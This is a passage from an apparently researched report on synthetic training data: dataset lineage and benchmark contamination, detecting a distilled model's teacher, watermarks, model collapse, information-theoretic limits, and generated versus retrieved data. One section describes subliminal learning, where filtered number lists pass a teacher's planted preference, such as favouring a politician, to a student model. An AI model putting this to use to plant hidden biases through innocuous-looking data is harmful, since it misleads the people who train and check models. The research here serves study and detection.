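Developers who combine datasets without knowing their ancestry can end up with the same material twice. Fast-Math-R1-SFT, for example, includes both OpenR1-Math-220k and a larger collection that already contains it. Li and colleagues counted examples whose instruction, input and output matched exactly, and found a redundancy rate of 5.3%. The rate exceeded 1% in 17 of the 83 datasets.

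The highest rate, 46.5%, was in open-instruct-v1. According to the graph, Self-Instruct's data reached it by two routes, directly and through Alpaca. But Alpaca took only the 175 seed tasks from Self-Instruct, so the second route can hardly explain that many exact copies. The graph can help researchers choose which datasets to compare, but they have to compare the texts to find out how much the datasets share and why.

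Test questions spread in the same way. Li and colleagues checked 4,406 questions from the Omni-MATH benchmark and found 1,672 of them (38%) in Caco-1.3M, a mathematics dataset whose documentation does not list the benchmark as a source. The questions came from two earlier datasets, which contain 79% and 58% of the benchmark. UltraFeedback, the dataset of GPT-4's ratings, includes 811 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A student model trained on such data may score well because the data included the human-written test questions, and a developer could wrongly credit the generated answers.

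These counts cover only exact matches, so they miss questions that a model has reworded. The links between datasets can still help identify possible overlap. One path leads from the TheoremQA benchmark through three other datasets to DeepMath-103K and then to ScaleDiff-Math, where models write new problems, so a search for copied sentences might find nothing.

### What the graph leaves out

Of the 430 datasets, 212 are roots, but people did not write all of them. Li and colleagues' selection of 31 important roots includes GPT4-LLM-Cleaned and a dataset made with Magpie. Magpie uses no seeds, so the human work behind its datasets is in the teacher's training, which the graph doesn't cover. A dataset can also look like a root because its developers did not mention their sources, and the agents can't recover undocumented sources.

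The links also don't record how much data was used from each source, though they do record the kind of use, such as copying, rewriting or generating new questions. If a developer copied 100,000 problems from one dataset and used ten examples from another as seeds, the graph would show one link to each. FineWeb alone accounts for 111 of the 971 links, probably because the agents counted many snapshots of the same web archive separately. Counting links therefore can't show what fraction of a dataset goes back to human work.

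The graph omits teacher models because every point in it is a dataset. For example, OpenR1-Math-220k consists of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to problems from NuminaMath. The graph links it to NuminaMath and can label the link as distillation, but it doesn't show the human work that went into R1.

### Recognising a teacher by its student

A student model's writing might reveal its teacher when the documentation doesn't. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained copies of GPT-2 on the outputs of five open models and tried to tell which student had which teacher. Comparing the words that students and teachers used hardly helped, but comparing their grammar worked better. For example, "The careful nurse checked the vial" and "The old engine needs a filter" share no content words, but both follow the pattern article, adjective, noun, verb, article, noun. A classifier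 that used only common four-word patterns of this kind picked the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

An earlier version of the student makes the job much easier. For a text y from a candidate teacher, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, calculate

f(y) = ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y)

where ℓ_S is the student's average loss per token on the text and ℓ_R is the earlier version's. Suppose the loss on teacher A's text fell from 0.90 to 0.60 during training, while the loss on teacher B's text fell from 0.55 to 0.50. The student still predicts B's text better, perhaps because B writes simply, but A's score is 0.30 and B's only 0.05, so A is the likelier teacher.

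The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that the researchers had trained, and from ten candidates for seven public models trained on R1's text. In one test, 32 training examples were enough to leave a recognisable mark. The method was less reliable at deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher, confirming only 13 of the 19 cases. When the true teacher was absent, it sometimes wrongly identified another model as the teacher if it had not been calibrated on that teacher.

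The method also failed completely on the public models when the researchers compared only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces. This matters for the dispute over DeepSeek because OpenAI does not show o1's full reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues tested R1 itself, o1 ranked near the top of the candidates, as did an early reasoning model from Alibaba. They call this result preliminary. Their reference was a much smaller DeepSeek model, so the score reflects every difference between that model and R1, including any model-written web pages in R1's pretraining data. One of the researchers also works at OpenAI, a party to the dispute.

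Outsiders often have no earlier version of a model to compare with. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, returned to grammatical patterns but corrected for how similar the candidate teachers are to one another. They tested 12 public models that other groups had developed from two of DeepSeek's distilled models, mostly by reinforcement learning. Their method identified R1 as the original teacher of all 12, on both mathematics and conversation. Wadhwa and colleagues' method identified it for nine models on mathematics and one on conversation.

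The result still depends on the list of candidates. Accuracy fell sharply when the list contained models closely related to the teacher. Some kinds of further training also hid the teacher's influence altogether. Jang and colleagues therefore warn that failing to detect a teacher doesn't show that the developer never used one. A match may also identify only a family of models. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) attributes two students with different base models to GPT, which points to OpenAI's models but not to a particular one.

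Even when a distilled model's teacher is correctly identified, not everything the model writes comes from that teacher. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares how probable each step of the distilled model's reasoning is under the teacher and under the student before distillation. It attributes a step to the teacher if the step is much more probable under the teacher. But the original student could often have produced the same step, only less frequently, so the attribution doesn't show whether training on the teacher's reasoning traces added a skill or brought out one the student already had.

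### Watermarks

The owner of a teacher model can make detection easier by watermarking its text. In the usual schemes, a secret key influences which of the plausible next tokens the model picks. This leaves a pattern that readers don't notice but someone with the key can find. A student trained on enough of the text picks up a faint version of the pattern.

In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) at Meta developed a test that needs only text from the suspected student. They applied it to 1,200 students of a watermarked model, with a false positive rate of one in a thousand. It identified 79% of the students when the watermark depended on short stretches of text and 45% when it depended on longer ones, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the best earlier test. The watermark survived compression and reinforcement learning, but further training on ordinary text weakened it.

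Anthropic has watermarked text from new Claude models since August 2026 and is adding the watermark to older ones. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the watermark may be unreliable on some older models when a customer changes the sampling settings. It also can't be used to trace text that customers collected before it existed, which presumably includes the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint of February 2026.

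### Traits that pass from teacher to student

A teacher can also affect a student in unintended ways. In *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024), Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues had two models, LLaMA 2 7B and Mixtral, answer the 52,000 Alpaca instructions. They then trained each of those models and LLaMA 2 13B on each set of answers. The instructions were harmless, but some students' answers more than doubled in length, and one measure of bias about disability rose from 7.7% to 13.9%.

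Student models also picked up their teachers' preferences between answers. Mixtral's choice of the better of two answers matched human judges' choice 67% of the time, but only 57% of the time after training on text from LLaMA, while LLaMA 2 7B matched human judges more often after training on text from Mixtral. Developers who use such a student to label preference data would pass the teacher's influence on to models trained on that data.

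These changes are poor evidence of which model was the teacher, because students did not always become more like their teacher. Some became less biased after learning from a more biased model. Toxicity rose in most students, perhaps because the new training weakened their earlier safety training.

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a student model picks up a teacher model's preferences from data that never mentions them. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher that it loved a certain animal or politician and had it continue lists of random numbers. After filtering out everything but numbers, they trained a student on 10,000 of the lists and asked it for its favourite. A version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 named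 Donald Trump in 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher told that it loved him, and in 0.06% after training on ordinary numbers. A simple classifier could hardly tell the two kinds of list apart.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a love of owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A simplified calculation suggests why. Let both models start with weights θ, and let the trait change the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On an input x, the teacher's output then changes by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce its squared error against the teacher's output, its weights change by

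δ = η J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η‖J(x)Δ‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or stays where it is, even if x is a list of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, its J(x) is different and the argument no longer holds. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments on Qwen and OLMo models. The internal direction that represents a trait in one model helped it predict text from a teacher of its own kind, but helped much less with text from the other.

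Skills can pass in this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters. They had it answer 11,000 everyday instructions, from which they removed anything about counting letters or spelling. They then trained a student with the same base model on these answers, and its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%, compared with 95% for the teacher. A lineage graph would link the student's data to Alpaca, the source of the instructions, but not to the letter-counting examples used to train the teacher.

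In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, text alone was not enough to pass on what the teacher had learned. They trained the teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs when it learned from the teacher's token probabilities, but none when it learned only from the teacher's text, as in imitation.

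How often this happens in real training is uncertain. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Mistral's Ministral, and found that a few of Qwen's preferences moved the wrong way. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a related trait can increase more in the student than the teacher's own trait does, so a test for one trait may miss what the student picked up.

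The most serious doubt comes from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Most of these experiments use LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaked at a certain number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named the wolf as its favourite in 50% of its answers with the prompt used in training, compared with 13% without it and 9% before training. Dubiński and colleagues also trained all their students with LoRA, so their results don't remove the doubt.

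### How far back can an outsider go?

With a well-documented open dataset, a reader can often trace the questions and source documents back through several generations to something people wrote, such as the MATH problems. The answers are harder to trace, because a reader may find out which model generated them but seldom what data that model was trained on.

Closed models come without a list of their training datasets, and testing a model's writing can at best identify a teacher that the tester thought to include. Even if such a test proved that a closed model had learned from R1, its ancestry could be traced little further, because DeepSeek has not listed the web pages used to train R1's base model. Tracing it further would require records that only the developers have, so it depends more on disclosure rules than on better tests.

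## Can generated data contain more than the human data behind it?

Even a complete record of where generated data came from would not show whether a pipeline had added anything to the human work it started from. The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that no processing of a dataset can increase the information it holds about the world. Yet student models often learn a great deal from generated data, and some small models learned more from rephrased pages than from new ones. The two main explanations are that a pipeline may take in information from outside its dataset, and that its computations may bring out something the dataset implies but a learner could not have worked out.

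### The data processing inequality

Information theory treats information as a reduction in uncertainty. If X is an unknown fact whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), its uncertainty, or entropy, in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between X and a dataset D is

I(X; D) = H(X) − H(X | D)

where H(X | D) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows D.

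Let Z be whatever a developer makes from D, such as a generated dataset or a trained model. X, D and Z form a Markov chain, written X → D → Z, if the fact can influence Z only through D. For someone who knows D, Z then holds no further information about X, so I(X; Z | D) = 0. The inequality states that in such a chain

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li and colleagues give a short proof. One can split the information that D and Z jointly hold about X in either order:

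I(X; D, Z) = I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

In a Markov chain, I(X; Z | D) is zero, so I(X; Z) = I(X; D) − I(X; D | Z). Since I(X; D | Z) is never negative, I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; D).

For example, suppose we want to know whether an opened medicine vial must be refrigerated, and yes and no are equally likely, so we start with 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose also that a nurse's web page has a 90% chance of being right. After we read it, the remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits, so the page provides 0.53 bits of information.

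A teacher model now restates the page and reverses its answer 5% of the time. The teacher's version is right 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.95, plus 0.1 × 0.05 for the cases where it reverses a wrong answer), so it carries 0.42 bits of information about the correct answer. Even if the teacher repeated that version in a million wordings, the student would still have only 0.42 bits.

The result changes slightly if the teacher rereads the page for every copy and makes its errors independently, because the student can compare the copies and work out what the page probably said. Three such copies give the student 0.51 bits. Further copies bring the total closer to 0.53 but never above it, because even a perfect reconstruction of the page is wrong 10% of the time. Random sampling doesn't raise this limit, because it varies the wording without adding information about the medicine.

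### Closed and open pipelines

Li and colleagues call a pipeline closed when nothing outside the model shapes the data it produces and trains on. If Zₜ is the model after round t and Dₜ is the text it generates, the chain is X → Zₜ → Dₜ → Zₜ₊₁, and therefore

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

The model can at best keep what it knew, and it usually loses some of that knowledge because it trains on a limited sample and learns imperfectly.

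In an example from their own work, the researchers repeatedly trained a judge model on its own earlier verdicts, with no outside standard to correct it. The judge had to infer from a conversation what the user wanted, then decide whether a reply met those wishes. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them in every round. It ended up rejecting nearly all of them, though each of its criticisms looked reasonable on its own.

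A pipeline is open when an external signal S also influences the data or the training. S might be the result of a test, a score from a fixed judge or feedback from a simulated environment. The limit then becomes

I(X; D, S) = I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The last term is the information about X that is in the signal but not in the dataset. Suppose a checker who has never seen the nurse's page is also right about the medicine 90% of the time, and the two make their errors independently. They agree 82% of the time, and when they do, their answer is right in almost 99% of cases. When they disagree, the student can only guess.

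| What the student has | Information about the fact (bits) |
|---|---|
| One restatement by the teacher, repeated any number of times | 0.42 |
| Three independent restatements | 0.51 |
| The page | 0.53 |
| One restatement and the checker's answer | 0.69 |
| The page and the checker's answer | 0.74 |

The checker's answer alone would provide 0.53 bits, but it adds only 0.21 bits to what the page provides because the two mostly overlap. Even so, a student with a garbled restatement and the checker's answer knows more than it could have learned from the page. If the checker were a model that had learned about the medicine only from the same page, its answer would add nothing.

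In many pipelines the signal works as a filter. Davis Blalock argues in a newsletter post that filtering, rather than generation, is the key to useful synthetic data. The model generates many samples, and the filter keeps those that resemble the data the developer wants. This works only if the model produces good samples often enough. Suppose a filter passes 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the model gets 30% of its answers right, 89% of the answers that pass are correct. If it gets 2% right, only 28% of them are.

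A filter can matter a great deal while adding very little information. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit. If a model writes a million solutions of 1,000 tokens each and software marks them, the marks hold at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, while the solutions total a billion tokens. The rest of the information comes from the model and the questions. But the marks may be the one thing the model lacked, because they show which of its solutions are likely to be correct.

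The signal also has to measure the right thing. Li and colleagues trained another judge to recognise correct solutions, but all their correct examples happened to come from Google's Gemini and all the incorrect ones from MiMo, which wrote shorter answers. The judge learned to tell long answers from short ones. Its training reward kept rising, but its accuracy on a balanced test did not improve.

### Which external signals do people supply?

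A signal can be external to a model and still be a human product. The kinds of signal that Li and colleagues discuss differ widely in this respect:

| External signal | Main source of its information |
|---|---|
| Answer keys and human rankings | People's knowledge and judgement |
| Rubrics and lists of principles | People's standards, sometimes by way of a model |
| A fixed teacher model | The text and labels from which the teacher learned |
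| A test suite | A programmer's or a model's idea of what the program should do |
| A proof checker | Axioms and rules that people chose, and the computation that applies them |
| A program's measured speed | The machine that runs it, though people decide what to measure |

Whether a pipeline is open to outside information depends on where one draws its boundary. When R1's traces improved a smaller Qwen model, the pipeline was open if the boundary is drawn around the student alone, since R1 held information that the student did not. If the boundary encloses both models and everything that people supplied to train them, R1's text adds nothing from outside, and the improvement came from moving information between the models.

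The same applies to a filter built from models. A commenter on Blalock's post noted that one such pipeline combined four models with a task definition that people had provided. The commenter expected the gains to fade once the final model had absorbed all of these constraints.

Measurements can add information that the human data did not contain. Suppose a model writes twenty versions of a sorting program and a computer times them. People built the computer and decided that speed mattered, but nobody knew beforehand how long each version would take.

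Proof checkers are harder to classify. Whether a proof is valid follows from the axioms and the rules of logic, so if the dataset D contains those, the verdict S is already determined and I(X; S | D) = 0. By this measure, a million checked proofs add no information to a page of axioms. Likewise, anyone who has the number 8,051 and knows how to multiply has all the information needed to find its factors, 83 and 97, but for a number with hundreds of digits, that information is of little practical use. Li and colleagues nevertheless list proof checkers among the signals that make a pipeline open, which makes sense only if the learner can't work out every consequence of what it has read.

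### What a learner with limited computing power can extract

Mutual information ignores the cost of computation. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes it into account. They imagine describing a dataset D in two parts: a program P that predicts the data, and the extra bits needed to correct the program's predictions. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that makes the total shortest:

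P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(D)]

|P| is the program's length in bits, P(D) is the probability it assigns to the data, and E stands for the average over the datasets that the source might produce. The length of the winning program, |P*|, is the dataset's epiplexity. It measures the structure that a learner with this much computing power can extract. The second part, E[log₂ 1/P*(D)], is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that learner.

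For example, suppose only three programs can run within the limit:

| Program | Length (bits) | Corrections (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Captures the main patterns | 50,000 | 800,000 | 850,000 |
| Captures finer patterns too | 300,000 | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |

The second program gives the smaller total, so the dataset has an epiplexity of 50,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 800,000. A string of coin flips has almost no epiplexity because no program predicts it better than guessing. The sequence 010101… also has almost none, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from how the loss falls. A long, substantial decline indicates that the network is learning a lot of structure.

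One of their experiments uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule uses one bit to give the result for each, so there are 256 rules. The researchers generated random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

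| Rule | What happens to a cell | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | It takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state | Everything, very quickly; low epiplexity |
| 30 | It turns on if its left neighbour is on or if at least one of the other two cells is on, but not both | Almost nothing; low epiplexity |
| 54 | It switches if at least one neighbour is on | More and more as training went on; high epiplexity |

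In all three cases the final row follows entirely from the first row and an eight-bit rule, so by ordinary information theory it contains no new information. For the models, though, the three rules were very different. Rule 15 only shifts and inverts the pattern at every step, while the outcome of rule 30 was effectively random to the models. Rule 54 creates shapes that travel along the row and collide. A model without enough compute to simulate all 48 steps can still improve its predictions by learning how these shapes behave.

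Another experiment with rule 54 shows how much this depends on the learner. Finzi and colleagues trained a model to write out the intermediate rows. With little computing power, it did worse than the model that predicted the final row directly. Above a certain amount of computing power, it suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped, probably because the model had learned to apply the short rule step by step and no longer needed the complicated shortcuts.

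The evidence that computation can create learnable structure is mostly experimental. Finzi and colleagues prove that a deterministic program can greatly increase time-bounded entropy, using the example of a pseudorandom number generator, which stretches a short key into a long string that looks random. They don't prove a comparable result for epiplexity, their measure of learnable structure, but they think it likely that no general limit ties the structure in a program's output to the program's length.

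If they are right, a theorem can follow from its axioms and still be new to any real learner. A dataset of proofs saves the learner a search it might never have completed, even though an unlimited reasoner would not need the proofs. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) similarly argues that simulating particle collisions turns structure implicit in the equations into a form a model can learn from.

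The same reasoning may help explain why rephrasing works. Finzi and colleagues trained models on a large collection of human chess games, with the moves placed either before or after the final position. Both versions contain the same information, but predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and the models that did so absorbed more structure. They were later better at judging which side had the advantage in a position, though no better at solving chess puzzles. So a model can learn more from human data when it is rearranged, but the gain doesn't extend to every task.

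Lydia Nottingham, a blogger who notes that she has no training in the field, objects to arguments of this kind that information also enters through the choice of the processing function, which in machine learning has usually been learned from a great deal of data. The objection is weak against rule 54, because picking one rule out of 256 takes only 8 bits. It is much stronger when the processor is a language model with billions of weights, as with the textbook chapter on intercoolers, which drew mainly on the generator's pretraining. Computation can create something new in both cases, but we can be sure that it did only in the first, because so little information went in.

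### Model collapse

A closed pipeline can also destroy information. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of collapse when each model learns from text that the previous one generated. In early model collapse, the models lose the rare parts of the original data. In late collapse, their output barely resembles that data and often varies very little.

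Sampling alone can remove rare information when each model learns from the previous model's output. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease, and each model generates a thousand documents to train the next. Even if every model perfectly reproduces the proportions in its training data, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the first set contains no mention of the disease, in which case no later set will either. The chance of losing it within ten generations is about 84%. Limits on what a model can represent and flaws in training add further errors.

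Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for the bell curve. If each generation estimates the mean and variance from a fixed number of samples drawn from the previous generation's curve, the variance eventually shrinks to zero, and the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

Researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and then on successive generations of its own output. The later models became worse at predicting real text. They produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some passages that it would never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

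Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on a collection of simple children's stories, then trained new models on the generated text over several rounds. The models got steadily worse when each round's text replaced the earlier data. When the new text was added to all the earlier data instead, the loss on held-out stories stayed the same or improved.

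Their mathematical analysis explains the difference in a simpler setting, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of input variables and T the number of examples added per round, the error after n rounds is

Replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

Accumulating: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Data from round i makes up only 1/i of the accumulated total when it arrives, so its noise contributes in proportion to 1/i². The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The researchers also considered purely synthetic datasets that grow as fast as the accumulated ones, for which the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

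| Error compared with the first model's | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the data | 10 | 100 |
| Replace it with ever larger synthetic datasets | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Keep all the data | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Larger quantities of synthetic text only slow the damage, while keeping the earlier data, including the original, stops it. However, the error in the last row never falls below the first model's. The theory shows that generated text need not ruin a model, which is a much weaker claim than saying it teaches the model something new. The lower loss in some of the language experiments may just be due to longer training, since the accumulated datasets were larger.

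The experiment also used "real" to describe synthetic data, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written all of the original stories. Keeping this dataset as a fixed reference prevented collapse, although its only link to human data was through the training of OpenAI's models.

Much of the later disagreement comes from differing definitions of "collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not, because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the accumulation study, conclude that the catastrophic scenarios mostly depend on deleting the real data in each round.

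*Context Collapse* (2026) reports the most worrying result on the other side, a proof that mixing in as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Similarly, if 0.1% of the measurements in a survey of people's height are 10 centimetres too high, the average will be off by 0.01 centimetres however many people the survey includes. The point at which a model stops improving can likewise depend on how bad the synthetic data is.

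Synthetic data also need not stay equally bad, because later models may write better text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse this situation for the bell curve. In each round, new real samples and samples from the latest model enter the dataset together, and the learner can't tell them apart. If αₜ is the expected generated share of the new batch in round t, and wₜ is the batch's share of the whole dataset, the estimates converge on the true distribution exactly when

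Σ (1 − αₜ) wₜ = ∞

Each term is the share of fresh real data that enters the dataset in that round. With batches of constant size, wₜ shrinks roughly as 1/t, so any fixed proportion of real data is enough, even 1%. The proportion can also shrink if it does so slowly. A proportion of 1/log t is enough, but 1/t is not, because the sum of 1/t² is finite.

But convergence can take a very long time. If less than half of each batch is generated, halving the squared error of the estimated mean takes about twice as much data, the same as with real data alone. If 90% is generated, it takes about 32 times as much. A developer who can identify and remove generated text therefore still gains a lot. Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern when they repeatedly trained an image generator with different shares of real pictures.

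By late 2026 researchers had settled the two simplest cases: repeatedly training a model on only its own latest output causes collapse, and mixing in real data mitigates it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs of the second result for six broad classes of simple model. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) cites work in which sufficiently good checking of the generated data also helps, as one would expect if the checker adds information from outside the model. These proofs don't cover large language models, whose developers select, rewrite and filter their data in ways the theory leaves out.

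Rare material is less certain to survive. Schaeffer and colleagues dismiss the catastrophic scenarios but take the loss of rare material seriously. In one of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on photographs of faces gradually stopped producing details such as glasses, even though all the earlier data stayed in the training set. A language model could similarly lose uncommon dialects, minority views or information about rare diseases, and its average score on ordinary text would hardly change.

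## What happens when the human data is used directly or withheld?

Keeping human data in the training mix prevents the worst forms of collapse, but that doesn't show how useful the human data is compared with generated data. To find out, researchers can train one model on the human data and another on data generated from it. They can also withhold human data and measure how much performance changes when generated data replaces it, which is the human data's replacement value.

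How synthetic data compares with human data depends heavily on which human data the researchers use. Suppose a developer wants a model that recognises types of aircraft. A hundred thousand generated pictures of aircraft will probably help more than a hundred thousand random photographs from the web, but mainly because few of the photographs show aircraft. The fair comparison is with the aircraft photographs that the image generator was trained on, since the developer could have used those directly.

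### Generated and retrieved aircraft

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, made this comparison with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about 2 billion captioned web images. In an earlier project, SynCLR, a model trained on Stable Diffusion's images of chosen subjects had outperformed a similar model trained on LAION-2B itself. The generated images could not hold more information than their source, by the data processing inequality, so Geng and colleagues suspected that the advantage came from choosing relevant subjects.

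They tested this on five tasks: recognising everyday objects and animals (the ImageNet benchmark), textures, aircraft, cars and flowers. They generated images by having a language model write captions, such as "a close-up of a pink rose in bloom", and using Stable Diffusion to make images from them. They retrieved images by searching LAION-2B for captions containing a class's name, or for images and captions with a similar meaning. They kept the 30% of images in each class that best matched the class's name according to CLIP, a type of model that scores how well images and text match. Finally, they further trained copies of another CLIP model on either the generated or the retrieved images.

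The search for aircraft found 139,000 usable images:

| Further training images | Aircraft accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9 |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7 |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7 |
| 500,000 generated | About 72 |
| 15,000 retrieved | About 72 |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7 |

Reaching an accuracy of about 72% took about 33 times as many generated images as retrieved photographs. This ratio understates the advantage of the retrieved photographs, because the researchers got these scores by freezing each model and training a simple classifier on its outputs, using the benchmark's own labelled photographs. Without that extra training, the model trained on 15,000 retrieved images named 39.5% of the aircraft correctly, and the one trained on 500,000 generated images named 28.9%.

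Retrieved images did at least as well as generated ones on the other four tasks. For textures, 110,000 generated images raised accuracy, measured without the extra classifier, from 56.3% to 59.6%, but adding more lowered it. For everyday objects, cars and flowers, generated images lowered this accuracy, which retrieved images never did.

Geng and colleagues found two reasons why the generated images were worse training data than retrieved photographs. The generated images contained blurs and other flaws, and they often got important details wrong. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but Stable Diffusion often drew the engines or wheels incorrectly. To separate the two causes, the researchers added noise to retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which introduced the model's typical flaws but left most of the content intact. Even a little added noise reduced accuracy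 on aircraft. With a moderate amount, the photographs had obvious flaws but still showed the right engines, and they remained much better training data than fully generated images. CLIP was little help in filtering out the mistakes because it gave high scores to generated pictures of flutes that a person would reject.

The result held when the researchers changed the captions, used two earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, and removed retrieved images that resembled the benchmark's training photographs. For aircraft, the model performed worse when trained on the full set of retrieved images plus generated ones than on the retrieved images alone.

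However, a developer can retrieve images only from an available collection. Many companies keep their training data secret, and privacy rules protect some collections. Stable Diffusion was the only modern image generator with public training data when Geng and colleagues did their study. Using the output of any other generator may be the only way to benefit from its training images. Geng and colleagues also suggest using generators to produce combinations that are rare or absent in the original data, which retrieval cannot supply.

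Better image generators have not clearly solved the problem. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025), classifiers trained on 130,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 recognised 59.2% of real photographs, compared with 55.9% for version 2.1 and 52.8% for the larger XL version. The researchers suspect the newer models produce less varied images. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports a similar decline across thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025. Neither study repeats the comparison with retrieved images, so the size of the gap for recent generators is unknown.

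Generated images can look much better as training data when they are compared with a weak baseline. In *LoFT* (2025), a few real photographs of each class guide the generator, and a model trained on its images easily outperforms one trained on those few photographs alone. This helps someone who has only 16 photographs of each class. But the generator has also learned from a vast number of other people's photographs, which the comparison leaves out.

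### The closest experiments with text

A text version of this experiment would need a teacher model whose training text is public. Researchers would have the teacher generate question-and-answer pairs, find an equal number of relevant pairs in its training text, and train the same student model on each set separately. Three studies come close to this design.

In *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used a language model to extract existing questions and answers from 18 million documents selected from Common Crawl, mostly from sites with educational material. Only about 30% of the documents contained any. Two models then tidied the pairs and added missing explanations, producing a final set of 10 million. Training on this set raised the MATH benchmark score of Mistral 7B, an open base model, from 11.2% to 36.7%.

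After training on the same set, Llama 3 8B averaged 54.3% across seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.4% for Meta's post-trained version. Mined pairs can evidently compete with an expensive post-training dataset. But Yue and colleagues did not compare them with an equal number of pairs generated by a teacher trained on the same web pages. Their pairs are also partly synthetic, because models wrote many of the explanations. People checked 50 of the rewritten pairs and found that 78% had improved and 10% contained new errors.

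*ReGen* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) compared retrieved and generated text more directly, but on simpler tasks, training classifiers to identify a text's topic or tell whether a review was positive. Its method retrieves training passages from Wikipedia, news articles and reviews. Over nine datasets, it did 4.3% better than the strongest competing methods, some of which generate their training text. The generators had not learned from the collection *ReGen* searched, though, so the retrieved passages may have suited the tasks better.

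In *FineInstructions* (2026), researchers turned about 18 million real users' queries into templates, filled them in from human-written documents, and pretrained models on the resulting instructions and answers. Models trained on this generated text gave better responses than models trained on the same number of tokens in the ordinary way. The generated text had two advantages. It drew on real people's queries as well as documents, and its format was close to that of the test.

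Retrieval may be less effective for text than for images. A captioned photograph of an A320 is already a training example, while a web page about the A320 seldom contains a question and a worked answer. Yue and colleagues gained little from training on their selected pages without first extracting question-and-answer pairs. Researchers could test this properly with a model such as Olmo 3, whose training data is public.

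### The last few human examples

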